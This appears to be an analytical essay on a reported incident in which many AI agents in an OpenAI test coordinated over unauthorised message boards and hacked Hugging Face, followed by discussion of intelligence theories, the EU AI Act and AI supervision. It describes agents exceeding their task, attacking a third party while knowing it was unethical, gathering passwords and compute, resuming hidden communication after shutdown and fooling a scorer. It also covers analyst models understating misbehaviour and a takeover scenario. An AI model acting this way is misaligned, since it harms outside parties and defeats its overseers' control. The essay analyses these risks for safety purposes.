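The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI hadn't included in the test. Hundreds of them attacked another company because of this false belief about their marking, when they could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. This looks like the work of a brilliant but practically clumsy system. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* points out that the test's public version does penalise such answers, so the agents' guess was reasonable. But they relied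 on it for days, and passing it from one agent to another didn't make it any more likely to be true.

The agents' skill at hacking fits the savant profile, though nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Sotos expects the danger to come from a malicious person using a savant, but in this case a badly designed test led to the attack without one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that gained five users for the app.

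The agents also cooperated much better than most people would have expected. One gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to risk their own scores to get information for the group. METR thinks that together they did things that even very long-running agents of similar ability would not have done alone. Cotra (2026), another investigator, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives a personal view.

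The altruism didn't extend to Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. They were socially capable, and indifferent to the people they harmed but not to one another. This is a concern for anyone hoping to build a caring machine, because a machine could feel real loyalty to other machines rather than to people. There were exceptions. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

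It is harder to say whether the agents were interested in power. METR describes nothing like a wish to rule people, and one of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful about the test. But agents did collect passwords, computing resources and control over other systems. Bostrom predicts this behaviour from machines that don't value power for itself but find it useful for something else. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so the lack of evidence for larger ambitions is only weak evidence that they had none.

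The incident fits the hot mess theory poorly. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Hundreds of agents made the same wrong move for much the same reason, which looks more like bias than variance. But they had been reading one another's messages, so they weren't making independent attempts at a task. An agent working alone might have drifted away from the attack, and the group may have kept its members focused on it.

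The case combines a savant's skill with poor practical judgement, in a group whose members helped one another. Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of this. OpenAI had seen the most useful early warning, which was agents communicating without permission. METR, citing OpenAI, says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In early July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed a weakness, erased the messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July, but agents were communicating again by the next day.

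To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could grow until they controlled the company. The fraction is hard to interpret because researchers have no agreed way to measure how far away a takeover is. Her scenario also requires agents that hide from people for a long time, whereas the agents in this incident mostly tried to fool a scorer. She replies that they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. The damage disclosed so far was limited, but the security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as an "inflection point in AI safety".

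### Rules for abilities and rules for uses

Oldenburg and colleagues think the two conceptions of intelligence also lead people to want different laws. Realists, who believe in a single universal capacity, tend to favour rules based on a system's general capability, such as licences for the most powerful models. Pluralists, who think intelligence takes many forms, tend to favour separate rules for each use, such as medicine or hiring. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by how people use a system.

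That describes only half of the Act. It bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on others, including systems that help employers choose whom to hire. It also has rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Oldenburg and colleagues cite a paper from 2021, when the Act was still a draft, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

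The Act also shows that lawmakers can write rules without first choosing a theory of intelligence. Someone who thinks that no single number can measure a mind may still accept the amount of training as a sign that a model needs a closer look, and a realist may want special rules for hospitals, where mistakes can kill people.

OpenAI's cyber levels concern one ability, regardless of what anyone wants to use it for, so they fit neither description. This seems a sensible way to deal with uneven systems, because a model can need strict controls on hacking even if it is very bad at running a café. But somebody has to think of the dangerous ability in advance. A list of thresholds for hacking, biology and persuasion could easily have left out a model's ability to organise 1,200 copies of itself.

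Either kind of rule could have failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. Rules for particular uses would barely have applied to an internal test, and rules that apply when a company releases a model would not have covered a prototype it never meant to release. The most relevant rule would have concerned how companies isolate and watch their systems during tests.

The two views also suggest different ways of supervising AI. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, some realist research assumes that people can use a weaker system that shares their aims to control a stronger one. The investigators had to try something similar. They had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that METR calls "often-unreliable". In one case quoted in the LessWrong discussion, an AI analyst failed to say clearly that an agent's behaviour was malicious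 and deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. METR had no specific evidence that either did this on purpose, but a supervisor that plays down misbehaviour offers little protection even if it does so unintentionally.

### What each picture tends to overlook

People who picture an enlarged human intellect tend to look for the danger inside one very clever machine and pay less attention to what it controls and who is using it. Stalin, with ordinary intelligence and a secret police, did more harm than a genius could do alone. They may also wait for machines to surpass humans in general before becoming alarmed, which would be too late for a warning. And because they expect a clever machine to have clever reasons for what it does, they are badly prepared for one that causes a disaster because it misunderstood how it was being scored.

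People who picture many separate abilities are better prepared for machines that are good at some tasks and bad at others. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, they often give priority to harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, and treat superintelligence as hypothetical. This makes it easy to dismiss a model because it can't sell an app and overlook that it can break into a company. They may also study each ability separately and miss what happens when one system, or a group of systems, combines several. In July, an expert looking only at hacking, only at recruiting or only at planning might have found nothing alarming.
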